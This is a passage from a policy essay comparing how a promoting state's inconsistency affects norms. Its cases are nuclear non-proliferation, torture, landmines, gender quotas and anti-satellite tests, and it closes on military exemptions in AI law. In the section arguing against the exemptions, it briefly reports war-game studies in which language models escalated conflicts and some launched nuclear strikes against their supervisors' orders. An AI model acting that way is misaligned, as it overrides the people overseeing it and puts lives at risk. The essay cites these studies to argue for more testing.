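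A nuclear guarantee is an unusual reward for compliance, because it relies on the very weapons the promoter asks others to do without. If the United States had disarmed to set an example, it might have lost its best means of persuading Japan or West Germany to abstain. Knopf doubts that the number of warheads matters much, because he found that allies judge guarantees by their relationship with Washington and the extent of defence cooperation. But a guarantee still needs some nuclear weapons behind it. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026) also reports complaints from China, Russia and countries in the Global South that guarantees undermine the non-proliferation regime.

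### Willingness to accept stricter rules

To tighten the treaty, the nuclear powers need the agreement of countries that have already given up nuclear weapons and see no reason to give up more. Scheinman finds little evidence that disarmament has ever secured such agreement. Review conferences, where members meet every five years to assess the treaty, tend to succeed when arms control is going well and fail when it is not. But he sees no direct evidence that periods of progress changed any country's behaviour on proliferation or produced the support needed to fix the treaty's weaknesses.

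He finds it easier to trace a harmful effect. Non-nuclear states have withheld support for stricter rules to extract commitments on disarmament. They did this with proposals to make the Additional Protocol a legal standard for inspections or nuclear trade, to discourage abuse of the treaty's withdrawal clause, and to restrict technologies that can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material. None of the three had been adopted after years of debate.

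Some of this resistance would probably continue even if the nuclear powers disarmed. South Korea wants to reprocess spent fuel because Japan may, and Arab governments are unlikely to forgo enriching uranium while Iran does it. For these countries, the complaint about disarmament is at most one of several reasons. The Additional Protocol is a better test because it limits what a country can hide without limiting what it can build. Members adopted it in the 1990s, when the American and Russian arsenals were shrinking, and later refused to make it compulsory. That sequence fits the linkage hypothesis, but the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 had also given governments a strong reason to want better inspections.

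Non-nuclear states may be withholding consent to a compulsory Additional Protocol as leverage, or their grievance may be an excuse. The nuclear powers could find out by offering something specific in return, such as ratification of the test ban. States using their consent as leverage should accept, while states making excuses would find another grievance. Until the nuclear powers make such an offer, the evidence cannot show whether their hypocrisy has lost them support or only given other states a convenient argument.

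Frustration with the nuclear powers also produced a rival treaty. In 2017 Mexico, Austria and a campaign by civil society groups brought about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which allows no country to have them. Scheinman counts about 80 countries that had signed by early 2021, none of which had nuclear weapons or was protected by America's. At the end of November 2026, as the treaty approached its first formal review, governments were looking for ways to verify disarmament and seeking help for communities harmed by nuclear weapons, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026).

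The countries behind the ban responded to the nuclear powers' inconsistency by adopting a stricter norm with no exemption, rather than by building bombs of their own. The nuclear powers have lost some control over the norm's content and now face a treaty that treats their arsenals as illegitimate, but the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons has not weakened as a result. Similarly, in the experiments on climate scientists, a wasteful lifestyle hurt the scientist's credibility far more than it hurt support for the policy.

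### The record in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while the two sides negotiated a new framework, and President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The two largest arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

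Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their review conference in New York in spring 2026, the third such failure in a row. The immediate cause was a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the text (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on a single regional dispute, as one had caused deadlock in 2015 and 2022.

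The draft had already become weaker on disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the five nuclear powers forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. They also removed mild requests for more transparency. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that a passage on nuclear guarantees and the stationing of nuclear weapons in allied countries got shorter with each draft and was eventually dropped. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that blaming Iran obscures how poor the draft was.

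The draft's weakness did not cause the failure, though Wan may be right about the draft itself. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, never put the text to a decision, so nobody learned whether any non-nuclear state would have rejected it for saying too little about disarmament. Many governments that objected to the weaker language were angry with the nuclear powers but still supported the norm, and they wanted the conference to express concern about Iran's violations.

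BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues that the nuclear powers now treat disarmament and non-proliferation as separate matters, demanding restraint from others while their own disarmament stalls, and that this imbalance erodes the treaty's authority more than any single crisis. The UN's disarmament chief gave the conference a similar warning. Sceptics in Washington draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Peters (2026), in *Deterring an Attack on the U.S. Trumps Non-Proliferation?*, writes that the United States spent forty years trying to reach a world without nuclear weapons and that nobody followed.

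In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss how to reduce nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps to limit arsenals, as the Arms Control Association noted in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, had at least named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal.

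By Knopf's standard, these are strong signs that the nuclear powers intend to keep their weapons. If he is right, the next few years should bring more resistance to new safeguards. A new nuclear programme would be harder to interpret, because American guarantees are also losing credibility. If South Korea built a bomb, it might be reacting to the failure of disarmament, but more likely to doubts that the United States would still defend it.

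### What carries over to AI

The nuclear case suggests that countries can accept unequal duties for decades if they get something in return. No AI treaty yet offers such an exchange, and the American and Chinese statements on human control of nuclear decisions apply equally to both countries. If the leading AI states wanted others to forgo the most powerful systems, they would have to offer something comparable to peaceful nuclear technology, such as access to their models, and probably also promise to limit themselves later. Leaving that promise vague would carry a risk, because Article VI's vague wording made the Non-Proliferation Treaty easier to sign but has given other members a reason to refuse stricter rules ever since.

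Refusal to accept new rules would do more harm in AI. A country can comply with the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for fifty years by not building a bomb, even if inspections never improve. Rules about testing AI models go out of date as the models improve, so the states and companies promoting them would have to keep asking others to agree to new ones. The nuclear powers' conduct seems to have hurt them most when they made requests like these.

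Security guarantees probably did the most to make up for American inconsistency on nuclear weapons, but they are poorly suited to AI. The United States could offer its allies protection against AI-enabled attacks, or a share in the benefits of its systems, and some might decide that they did not need frontier models of their own. China, the country the United States most needs to persuade, would not trust an American guarantee and has the industry to compete.

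The nuclear record suggests that rivals bargain over reciprocal limits. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump told Fox News before the Shenzhen meeting that China responds to his wish that it stop building nuclear weapons by asking whether he will cut the American arsenal by 2,000. China has traditionally refused arms control talks until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. An account affiliated with its state broadcaster has similarly demanded that American AI companies first face the same rules.

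Such bargains are easier when each side can count what the other has. New START could limit deployed warheads to 1,550 because inspectors can find the missiles and bombers that carry them. A developer can copy an AI model in minutes, and the number of copies is a poor measure of what the model can do. Data centres and advanced chips are easier to count and, like uranium enrichment plants, they serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. Counting them could help rivals check a reciprocal limit. It would do less to persuade everyone else that the leaders meant to hold back, since decades of falling warhead numbers did not persuade the non-nuclear states.

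The nuclear powers also had an easier request to make than AI leaders do. Most countries never tried to build a bomb, which is expensive, provokes neighbours and earns nothing, so many had good reasons to abstain whatever the five did. In the adoption model's terms, the norm's direct benefits often outweighed its burdens. Powerful AI systems bring in revenue and could bring scientific and military advantages, and the companies and governments able to build them are already doing so. Self-interest gives them much less reason to hold back, so the promoter's own conduct is likely to matter more.

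## Torture, landmines, quotas and satellite tests: four comparisons

The kinds of inconsistency are easier to tell apart in four other cases than in the case of nuclear weapons. In all four, the United States promoted the norm. It helped write the ban on torture and later broke it. It called for an end to anti-personnel landmines but stayed out of the treaty that bans them. It backed missions that introduced quotas for women in foreign parliaments while having no quota in Congress. In 2022 it gave up a kind of anti-satellite test that it had previously carried out, and asked others to do the same.

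### Measuring a norm's strength

Governments can keep praising a norm after they stop obeying it, so a single measure of its strength can mislead. In *Breaking the Ban?*, Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) used four measures to judge how American conduct affected the ban on torture.

- Concordance is whether states still regard the norm as legitimate. Ratifications of treaties, and the opt-outs that states attach to them, are evidence of this.
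- Third-party reactions are what other states do when someone violates the norm. They may condemn or penalise the violator, keep quiet or applaud.
- Compliance is how closely states' conduct matches the norm.
- Implementation is whether states build the norm into their laws and institutions. Schmidt and Sikkink also ask whether anyone enforces those laws.

### Breach: American torture after 2001

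The United States played a large part in drafting the UN Convention against Torture and ratified it in 1994. In 1999 it told the UN that no exceptional circumstances could justify torture. But from late 2001 to early 2009 the CIA secretly kidnapped suspected terrorists, held at least 119 people in hidden prisons abroad and tortured some of them. Government lawyers wrote memos in which they defined torture very narrowly and argued that the president could override the ban, while officials assured the public that America did not torture.

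Schmidt and Sikkink found little change in concordance. No state withdrew from the UN convention or the two regional treaties on torture, and membership of the UN convention grew from just over 120 in 2000 to 162 in 2017. But ten of the forty or so states that joined after 2000 refused to recognise the committee that monitors the convention, compared with five of the earlier members. This may only mean that reluctant governments join late. Four also declined to accept the convention's definition of torture where it conflicted with their own law, as the United States had done in 1994. Other governments were stricter about such opt-outs than before, and 26 lodged formal objections after 2000.

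Schmidt and Sikkink studied reactions by searching the 251,287 American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks obtained. The cables record what foreign officials told American diplomats in private, so they are close to the confidential evidence needed to answer Polansky's doubts about whether hypocrisy harms states much. The collection contains no top-secret cables and covers some countries much better than others.

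The cables show that American conduct made allies less willing to cooperate with the United States. Dutch ministers worried that prisoners taken by their special forces would end up in Guantanamo Bay, which delayed a deployment to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years. Finland's parliament delayed an extradition treaty until 2007. Britain began to require a formal request for every American intelligence flight through the country. These governments were defending the norm, so American hypocrisy hurt the United States but did little damage to the norm itself.

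Governments that tortured people found the American example useful. A European official said in 2004 that Sudan had borrowed the American idea of "illegal combatants" to justify its own actions. In a UN debate in 2007, five governments, including those of China, Iran and Cuba, replied that America's abuses disqualified it from criticising other countries' human rights records. None of them defended torture, and Schmidt and Sikkink found no state that did.

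The compliance measure is a torture score from 0 to 2, which researchers assign to each country based on the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. The world average got worse during the 1980s, when the United States was still defending the norm, and stayed roughly flat after 2000. Implementation kept improving. For example, the number of countries with a standing invitation to UN human rights investigators rose from 32 in 2001 to 94 in 2011.

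The results differ for the countries that helped the CIA. A 2013 report by the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, identified 53 such countries. Thirteen only let aircraft pass through. The other 40 helped with kidnappings, hosted secret prisons or tortured prisoners on the CIA's behalf. Before 2001, the average torture score of these 40 did not differ significantly from everyone else's. Afterwards, it became worse than that of the countries that took no part.

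*Partners in Crime*, a 2018 article by Schmidt and Sikkink, had already tested this with data on 168 countries from 1992 to 2011. They compared how the 40 partners and the other countries changed over time, allowing for civil war, terrorist attacks, wealth, American military aid and other influences. On a scale from 0 to 8 that combines torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, the 28 autocratic partners scored about 0.29 points worse than they otherwise would have. The 12 democratic partners scored 0.13 points worse, which could have been chance. The contrast is clearest for disappearances, where the autocracies got worse by 0.14 points on a two-point scale and the democracies did not get worse.

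In a note to their 2018 article, Schmidt and Sikkink report that they found no significant effect when they ran the same analysis on torture scores alone. They suggest that disappearances and political imprisonment drove the overall result. The 2019 comparison of torture scores is simpler and lacks the controls. The partners may therefore have adopted the practice of making people disappear into secret custody more than torture itself.

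Events in East Africa fit that reading. Kenya, Somalia, Djibouti and Ethiopia all began helping the CIA in 2002 or 2003, and only Ethiopia had a record of disappearances in the five years before 2002. In 2007 Kenya sent 85 refugees with suspected terrorist links to Somalia, which handed them to Ethiopia, and their captors did not let them contact their families or embassies. The Gambia helped the CIA seize two men in 2002, and in 2006 it held at least 27 people incommunicado after an alleged coup attempt. When an American official objected, the speaker of the Gambian parliament compared the arrests to Guantanamo and said that "such things even happen in developed countries."

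Bode and Huelss's theory that practice creates norms requires evidence like the speaker's answer, which cites another state's conduct as a precedent. But there are possible explanations other than copying. The CIA gave some partners money and skills, and may have strengthened their intelligence agencies against their courts. Some governments may have agreed to help because they already meant to treat their opponents more harshly. The two groups were similar before 2001, which makes this less likely, but Schmidt and Sikkink accept that their data cannot prove causation.

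They explain the difference between autocracies and democracies mainly by whether officials expected to answer for what they did. An Irish official warned the Americans in 2004 that if a plane carrying prisoners stopped at Shannon airport, government lawyers might have to conclude that Ireland was violating the torture conventions. Such fears were justified. An Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence, along with two Italians, over the kidnapping of a man in Milan, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Macedonia, Poland, Italy, Romania and Lithuania. Voters could punish complicity too. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Political Costs of Abusing Human Rights* (2021) describes research showing that left-of-centre governments suffered more political damage than right-of-centre ones for helping the CIA.

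### Was the torture norm dying?

While the CIA programme was still running, McKeown's *Norm regress* (2007) argued that the norm against torture was dying in the country that had been its most important promoter. Members of the Bush administration had presented torture as a necessary tool against terrorism, and many Americans had come to accept it. *How Norms Die* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014) summarises Christopher Kutz's similar conclusion that the American norm against torture was probably dead, with opinion polls as the best evidence.

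McKeown concedes that most of the world still accepted the norm against torture, but predicts that further torture by liberal states could cause an international crisis. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, objected that McKeown's evidence came from American opinion and that the proper test was how other governments reacted. Schmidt and Sikkink later studied those reactions. They agree with McKeown that support for the norm fell inside the United States, but on their evidence the breach may have changed opinion more there than among the foreign governments the United States had been urging to comply.

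Violations can make a rule more exact. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) traces how this happened to the ban on torture. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that five British interrogation techniques, including sensory deprivation, were inhuman but did not amount to torture. Israel and the United States later cited that judgment to defend their own methods. The UN Committee against Torture rejected the argument and found Israel in violation in 1997 and the United States in 2006.

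In 2008 the committee turned these findings into a general statement of what the convention requires. It said that the threat of terrorism justifies no exception to the ban on torture, that the ban applies wherever a state has effective control, and that states may not use lesser forms of ill-treatment either. The State Department denied that the statement had any legal effect, but the UN General Assembly endorsed its main points the same year and human rights courts now cite it. In 2014 the American government accepted that its earlier methods had been torture.

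Lesch's account depends on an institution with the authority to judge. The committee could not punish anyone, but it could stop practices from becoming accepted exceptions by saying they were violations. The British case shows the opposite risk, because later violators could quote a lenient ruling.

Dislike of American power does not fully explain the strength of the resistance. In the same years the United States claimed a wider right of self-defence, covering attacks on states that shelter terrorists. Most governments had rejected a similar claim when it bombed Libya in 1986. After the attacks of September 2001 its allies supported the claim, and Russia and China did not block it. Many of these states also faced terrorism and could see a use for the wider right.

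### Non-membership: the landmine ban

In 1994 President Clinton asked the UN General Assembly to work towards eliminating anti-personnel mines. When governments negotiated a ban three years later, his administration wanted exceptions, chiefly for the mines defending South Korea. The other negotiators refused, and in December 1997 they signed a treaty in Ottawa that allows no reservations. The United States did not join it.

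US policy then changed with almost every president. Clinton aimed to join the treaty by 2006 if the army found alternatives to the mines. George W. Bush abandoned that aim in 2004. Barack Obama banned the use of anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024 Biden nevertheless approved sending such mines to Ukraine, which belongs to the treaty and had promised never to acquire them.

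The United States has changed its landmine policy more than its conduct. It has laid almost no anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and it became the largest funder of mine clearance. According to the United Nations, Ruth Bottomley, who researches funding for the annual Landmine Monitor report, has warned that clearance programmes are vulnerable because they rely heavily on a few donors, above all the United States. The American record is decoupling in reverse, because the United States has complied with much of the norm without adopting it.

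For more than 25 years, the United States stayed out of the Ottawa Treaty without doing it much visible harm. Membership reached 166 countries, with the Marshall Islands and Tonga joining as late as 2025 (Landmine Monitor, 2025). *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and that for years even the major powers outside the treaty largely avoided using mines. Canada, Norway and a campaign that won the Nobel Peace Prize had promoted the ban from the start, so its supporters never depended on Washington for leadership.

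Then five members left. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), and each withdrawal took effect six months later. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The treaty had 162 members in December 2026, so another country joined while these five were leaving.

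The pattern of withdrawals suggests that Russia prompted them. The United States had been outside the treaty since 1997, so its absence alone cannot explain a sudden change 28 years later. If its retreats in 2004 and 2020 had encouraged others to leave, some members should have left soon after, probably from several regions, but none did. All five countries that withdrew border Russia, and all five cited the threat that followed its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines on a huge scale, which Ukraine's foreign ministry complains gives "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

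Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the landmine treaty, so fear of Russia does not fully explain why other countries left. Norway hosted the final negotiations in 1997, and leaving would have meant rejecting a treaty it helped create. Its border with Russia is also much shorter than Finland's.

The timing does not rule out that American conduct contributed to the withdrawals. Biden may have made mines look respectable again by supplying them to a treaty member four months before the Baltic states and Poland announced their plans. Doubts about whether the United States would defend its allies also gave those countries a reason to want every available weapon, but those doubts concern American reliability, not hypocrisy over mines. Researchers could look for evidence that the transfer mattered by checking whether ministers and members of parliament cited it when they argued for withdrawal.

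The departing governments gave formal notice and public reasons before leaving, so they treated the treaty as binding until they left. Ukraine's approach was more damaging. The treaty does not let a country leave during a war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow either. If other members accept the suspension, the ban will have an exception for wartime, when mines are mainly used. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020.

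In the adoption model, the invasion raised c, the cost of following the norm, for the countries nearest to Russia. The ban's supporters designed it to bind its members whatever their enemies do, because its purpose is to protect civilians. But governments that expected to be invaded came to see it as a bargain that depended on both sides complying, and their enemy had never joined.

### Promotion without practice at home: quotas for women

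In 1991, Argentina passed the first national law requiring parties to nominate a minimum share of women. Dozens of developing countries have since adopted such laws or reserved seats for women in parliament. The United States has no quota of either kind and has never ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, which it signed in 1980. But it was among the main backers of the international missions that encouraged quotas in countries recovering from war.

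Afghanistan is the clearest example. Its 2004 constitution, written with heavy American and UN involvement, guaranteed women at least two seats per province on average in the lower house of parliament. In the 2005 election, women won 68 of the 249 seats, or 27%. At the time, women held about 15% of the seats in the US House of Representatives.

In *International Politics and the Spread of Quotas for Women in Legislatures*, Sarah Bush (2011) explains such cases by what governments stood to gain. In some countries, a peace mission that was building democratic institutions promoted quotas directly. Other countries adopted them without being asked, to show donors and foreign observers that they were committed to democracy. In statistical tests, developing countries were more likely to adopt quotas if they hosted such a mission, depended on foreign aid or invited international election monitors.

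If governments adopted quotas to please donors, it made little difference whether the donors had quotas themselves. A quota's value also doesn't depend on other countries having one. An Afghan woman's seat in parliament is worth the same to her and her voters no matter how few women sit in the US Congress, so g, the adoption model's term for the promoter's compliance, is close to zero.

Compliance with gender quotas was unusually easy to secure because anyone can count the women in a parliament. A government that reserves seats for women has to fill them with women, whatever its motives, whereas a government that signs a torture convention to please donors can keep torturing people in secret.

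Countries that adopted quotas for women may instead have been following promoters with better records. Parties in Norway and Sweden had used quotas of their own since the 1970s and 1980s, and the UN's 1995 conference on women in Beijing had called for more women in decision-making. Women's movements inside the adopting countries also campaigned for quotas. In Iraq, Paul Bremer, the American who ran the occupation, reportedly opposed a quota, but Iraqi women pressed for one until the interim constitution of 2004 set a goal of a quarter of the seats for women.

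The two quotas also fared differently after the Americans left. Afghanistan's ended in 2021 when the Taliban dissolved parliament and overthrew the entire constitution, though they did not single out the quota. Iraq kept its quota after American troops withdrew in 2011, and in 2021 women won more than 90 of 329 seats, comfortably above the minimum. A norm introduced with foreign money can survive after the money stops if people in the country have their own reasons to defend it.

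### Restraint after past practice: anti-satellite tests

Four countries have used missiles to destroy their own satellites: the United States in 1985 and 2008, China in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in November 2021. Each test scatters fragments that can destroy other satellites. The Chinese test produced more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. The Russian test forced the crew of the International Space Station, including its Russian members, to shelter in their capsules.

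In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth, and invited other countries to make the same promise. The United States was promoting a norm that it had broken in the past but now followed. Its promise was unconditional, whereas in 1985 Congress had barred tests against objects in space only for as long as the Soviet Union kept to a moratorium it had announced two years before.

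Canada made the pledge within weeks, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France followed before the end of 2022. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made it, including every member of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on all states to commit not to carry out such tests. A year later, nearly 120 of the governments that voted for it had not made the commitment.

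Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. The United States is therefore the only country to have destroyed a satellite with a missile and then promised not to do it again. None of the 36 countries that later made the same promise had carried out such a test, so most were giving up something they were unlikely to do anyway. They also had an interest in keeping orbits clear of debris, and most were American allies.

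The refusals have at least two explanations. Russia and China objected that the pledge did not restrict the weapons themselves, and they preferred their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which they first proposed in 2008. The pledge does let the United States keep its missiles and test them without hitting anything. The United States had already shown twice that it could destroy a satellite, so it had less to learn from a third attempt, and it has more satellites to lose than any other country. A country still developing such a missile would give up more by making the same promise. But Russia and China might have refused any American proposal in 2022, two months into the war in Ukraine, and objecting to the pledge's narrow scope also let them avoid accepting a limit.

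Compliance is hard to judge. No country destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after the pledge, but only four such tests had taken place in the fifteen years before it, so a three-year gap is not unusual. It would be better evidence if Russia, China or India aimed a planned test at an empty point in space when its engineers would have preferred a real target. That would show that the norm, or at least the criticism that follows a test, had influenced a government that never accepted the norm.

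### The four cases together

| Case | American conduct | What others did | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | Secret breach | Most upheld the ban; autocratic partners abused prisoners more | Partners already planned to be harsher, or gained money and skills |
| Landmines | Non-membership, with little use | Most countries joined; five neighbours of Russia later left | The Russian threat explains the exits better than American conduct |
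| Quotas for women | Promotion without a quota at home | Dozens of developing countries adopted quotas | Aid, Nordic examples and local campaigns |
| Anti-satellite tests | Restraint after two tests of its own | 36 countries followed; Russia, China and India did not | Followers had no tests to give up; rivals distrusted the proposal |

In the torture case, the damage abroad appeared mainly among governments that took part in the breach, though some others, such as Sudan, imitated it opportunistically. Taking part taught governments things they would not have learned from newspapers, including how to run a secret prison and how little the United States minded. If this holds more widely, the damage from a promoter's breach may depend more on how many accomplices it recruits than on how many people hear about it.

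The bans on torture and landmines also had defenders who acted independently of the United States. European courts, the UN committee, Canada, Norway and the landmine campaigners all had reasons and means to keep upholding the bans. Both norms were well established before American conduct or Russian aggression tested them, so their survival is weaker evidence about new norms.

Supporters of a norm can protect it only where they can influence the conduct it covers. The European Court of Human Rights could order Poland to compensate the CIA's prisoners, but it could not rule against the United States. The 36 governments that joined the American pledge on satellite tests cannot stop Russia from conducting one. Governments without frontier AI companies would be in a similar position if the United States or China abandoned a safety norm, because they would have little leverage beyond access to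 their markets.

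## Military exemptions in AI rules

The European Union's AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk and regulates it closely, but the Act does not cover a system that picks targets for an air strike. Governments have separated civilian from military AI in most of the rules they have agreed so far, and have applied weaker rules or none to military AI. Such an exemption is open and breaks no promise, but it can still weaken a norm if other countries copy it, or if they see no reason to restrain their armed forces while the country promoting the norm leaves its own unrestrained.

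### The wording of the exemptions

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act limits the Act to areas covered by EU law and leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so it covers a private contractor that runs such a system for an intelligence agency as well as the agency itself.

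The word "exclusively" narrows the Act's military exemption. According to the Act's preamble, a company that sells one system for both civilian and military purposes has to comply, and so does anyone who uses a military system for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily. But an army that buys a civilian system can use it in war without following the Act's rules for users.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it exempted only military systems. Member states' governments then negotiated an exemption for national security, which is much broader because it applies in peacetime and at home. The Act bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places. A government could try to avoid that ban by giving the same cameras to its intelligence service.

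The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, treats defence and security differently. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention's scope, so armed forces face no conditions under the convention. Parties also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, human rights and democratic institutions. The convention creates no procedure for checking that security agencies meet this condition.

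### A separate track for armed forces

Governments have discussed military AI mainly through voluntary declarations. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and reissued it that November with the first group of supporting countries. More than fifty governments eventually endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. Endorsing governments promise, among other things, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to test systems throughout their working lives, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Each government judges its own compliance. The February version also called for human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left that out.

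The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Both the United States and China endorsed the first summit's Call to Action in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries including the United States endorsed a more detailed document that mentioned human control over nuclear weapons, but China declined. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final list of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries remained free.

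These documents also set lower standards than a civilian safety law does. Natorski (2025) finds in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments in many international forums describe AI as inevitable. In the 2023 Call to Action, they declared that it "will drastically impact the future of military operations". Governments that start from this assumption will mostly discuss how armies should use AI, and seldom whether armies should give up some uses.

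### Arguments for and against exempting the military

European institutions can say that they had no choice about the military exemption. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Council of Europe's statute has excluded national defence from its work since 1949. If these legal limits fully explain the exemption, it is no evidence either way about whether Europeans mean what they say about AI safety.

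Limits on the EU's legal authority probably don't fully explain the AI Act's military exemption. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that a government cannot escape EU privacy law merely by invoking national security when it orders telephone companies to hand over data. The drafters of the AI Act could have used the same reasoning to cover private contractors, but they exempted them instead. The EU's defence research fund, set up in 2021, may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without meaningful human control over the decision. Withholding money is easier than regulating an army, but the restriction shows that the EU can act on military AI when its members agree.

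Secrecy is a better reason for exempting military AI. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to document how the systems work and to register many of them in a database. An army that did this for its targeting software would help its enemies find weaknesses in it. But this justifies confidential inspection more than no inspection, and countries already let cleared officials examine secret weapons and intelligence programmes.

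Defenders of the exemptions also point out that the laws of war already apply. Armies may not attack civilians, whatever tools they use, and the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. But few countries are known to carry out such reviews systematically. The laws of war also govern attacks more than the design of systems, and they largely don't cover an intelligence agency that watches its own citizens in peacetime.

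The main argument against the exemptions is that they cover the uses of AI that could kill the most people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments that put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In the first study, all five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them turned to violence or nuclear weapons in rare cases. In a later study of twelve models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. The models are now old and the wars were fictional, so the results are weak evidence of how a current system would behave in a real headquarters. But they suggest that military systems need at least as much testing as software that ranks job applicants.

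### Have other countries copied the clause?

Laws in South Korea and Vietnam and a bill in Brazil follow the EU in regulating AI according to risk and in exempting AI used exclusively for purposes such as defence. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does not apply to AI that serves only national defence or security. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, excludes activities that serve only defence, security or cryptography. The bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 excludes systems used only for national defence.

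That is good evidence that the drafters had read the European text, but weaker evidence that Europe's example caused the exemptions. Governments exempted their armed forces from technology laws long before the AI Act. China's Data Security Law of 2021 leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Canada's government proposed an AI law in 2022 that would not have covered its defence and intelligence agencies. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed neighbour and would very likely have exempted its military regardless of what the EU did. Drafting records could show that Europe's example was the cause if they revealed that officials had first planned to cover the military and then cited the European clause as a reason not to.

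Europe's military exemption probably did little to discourage other countries from adopting civilian AI rules, since a Korean law on hiring software protects Korean applicants regardless of what European armies do. It may even have helped, by letting governments pass laws that their generals would otherwise have blocked. But the norm that spread excludes military AI, and each new law with the same exemption makes that exclusion look more normal.

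### Autonomous weapons: positions and conduct

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Limits on such weapons depend much more on reciprocity than civilian rules do, because a country that gives up the weapons could lose a war to one that keeps them.

China says it favours a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines the banned weapons very narrowly. Its papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022 list five characteristics, all of which a weapon must have to be banned: it is lethal, it operates without human control for its whole task, nobody can stop it after launch, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that go beyond what people expected. A drone that hunts people on its own but has an off switch would be legal under this ban. Armies have little use for a weapon they cannot stop, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate ones,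 so China could accept the ban while in effect exempting any weapon it is likely to want.

The United States does not claim to want a ban on autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to approve each attack. Officials may authorise autonomous weapons after a senior review. Russia maintains that existing law is enough.

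The UN General Assembly has voted on the subject every year since 2023. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution. China was among the fifteen countries that abstained, while the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. In December 2025 the Assembly approved a new resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. This time the United States and Israel joined Russia in voting against it, and China abstained again.

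The United States also changed its vote on a broader resolution about military AI, from yes in 2024 to no in 2025. It said the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

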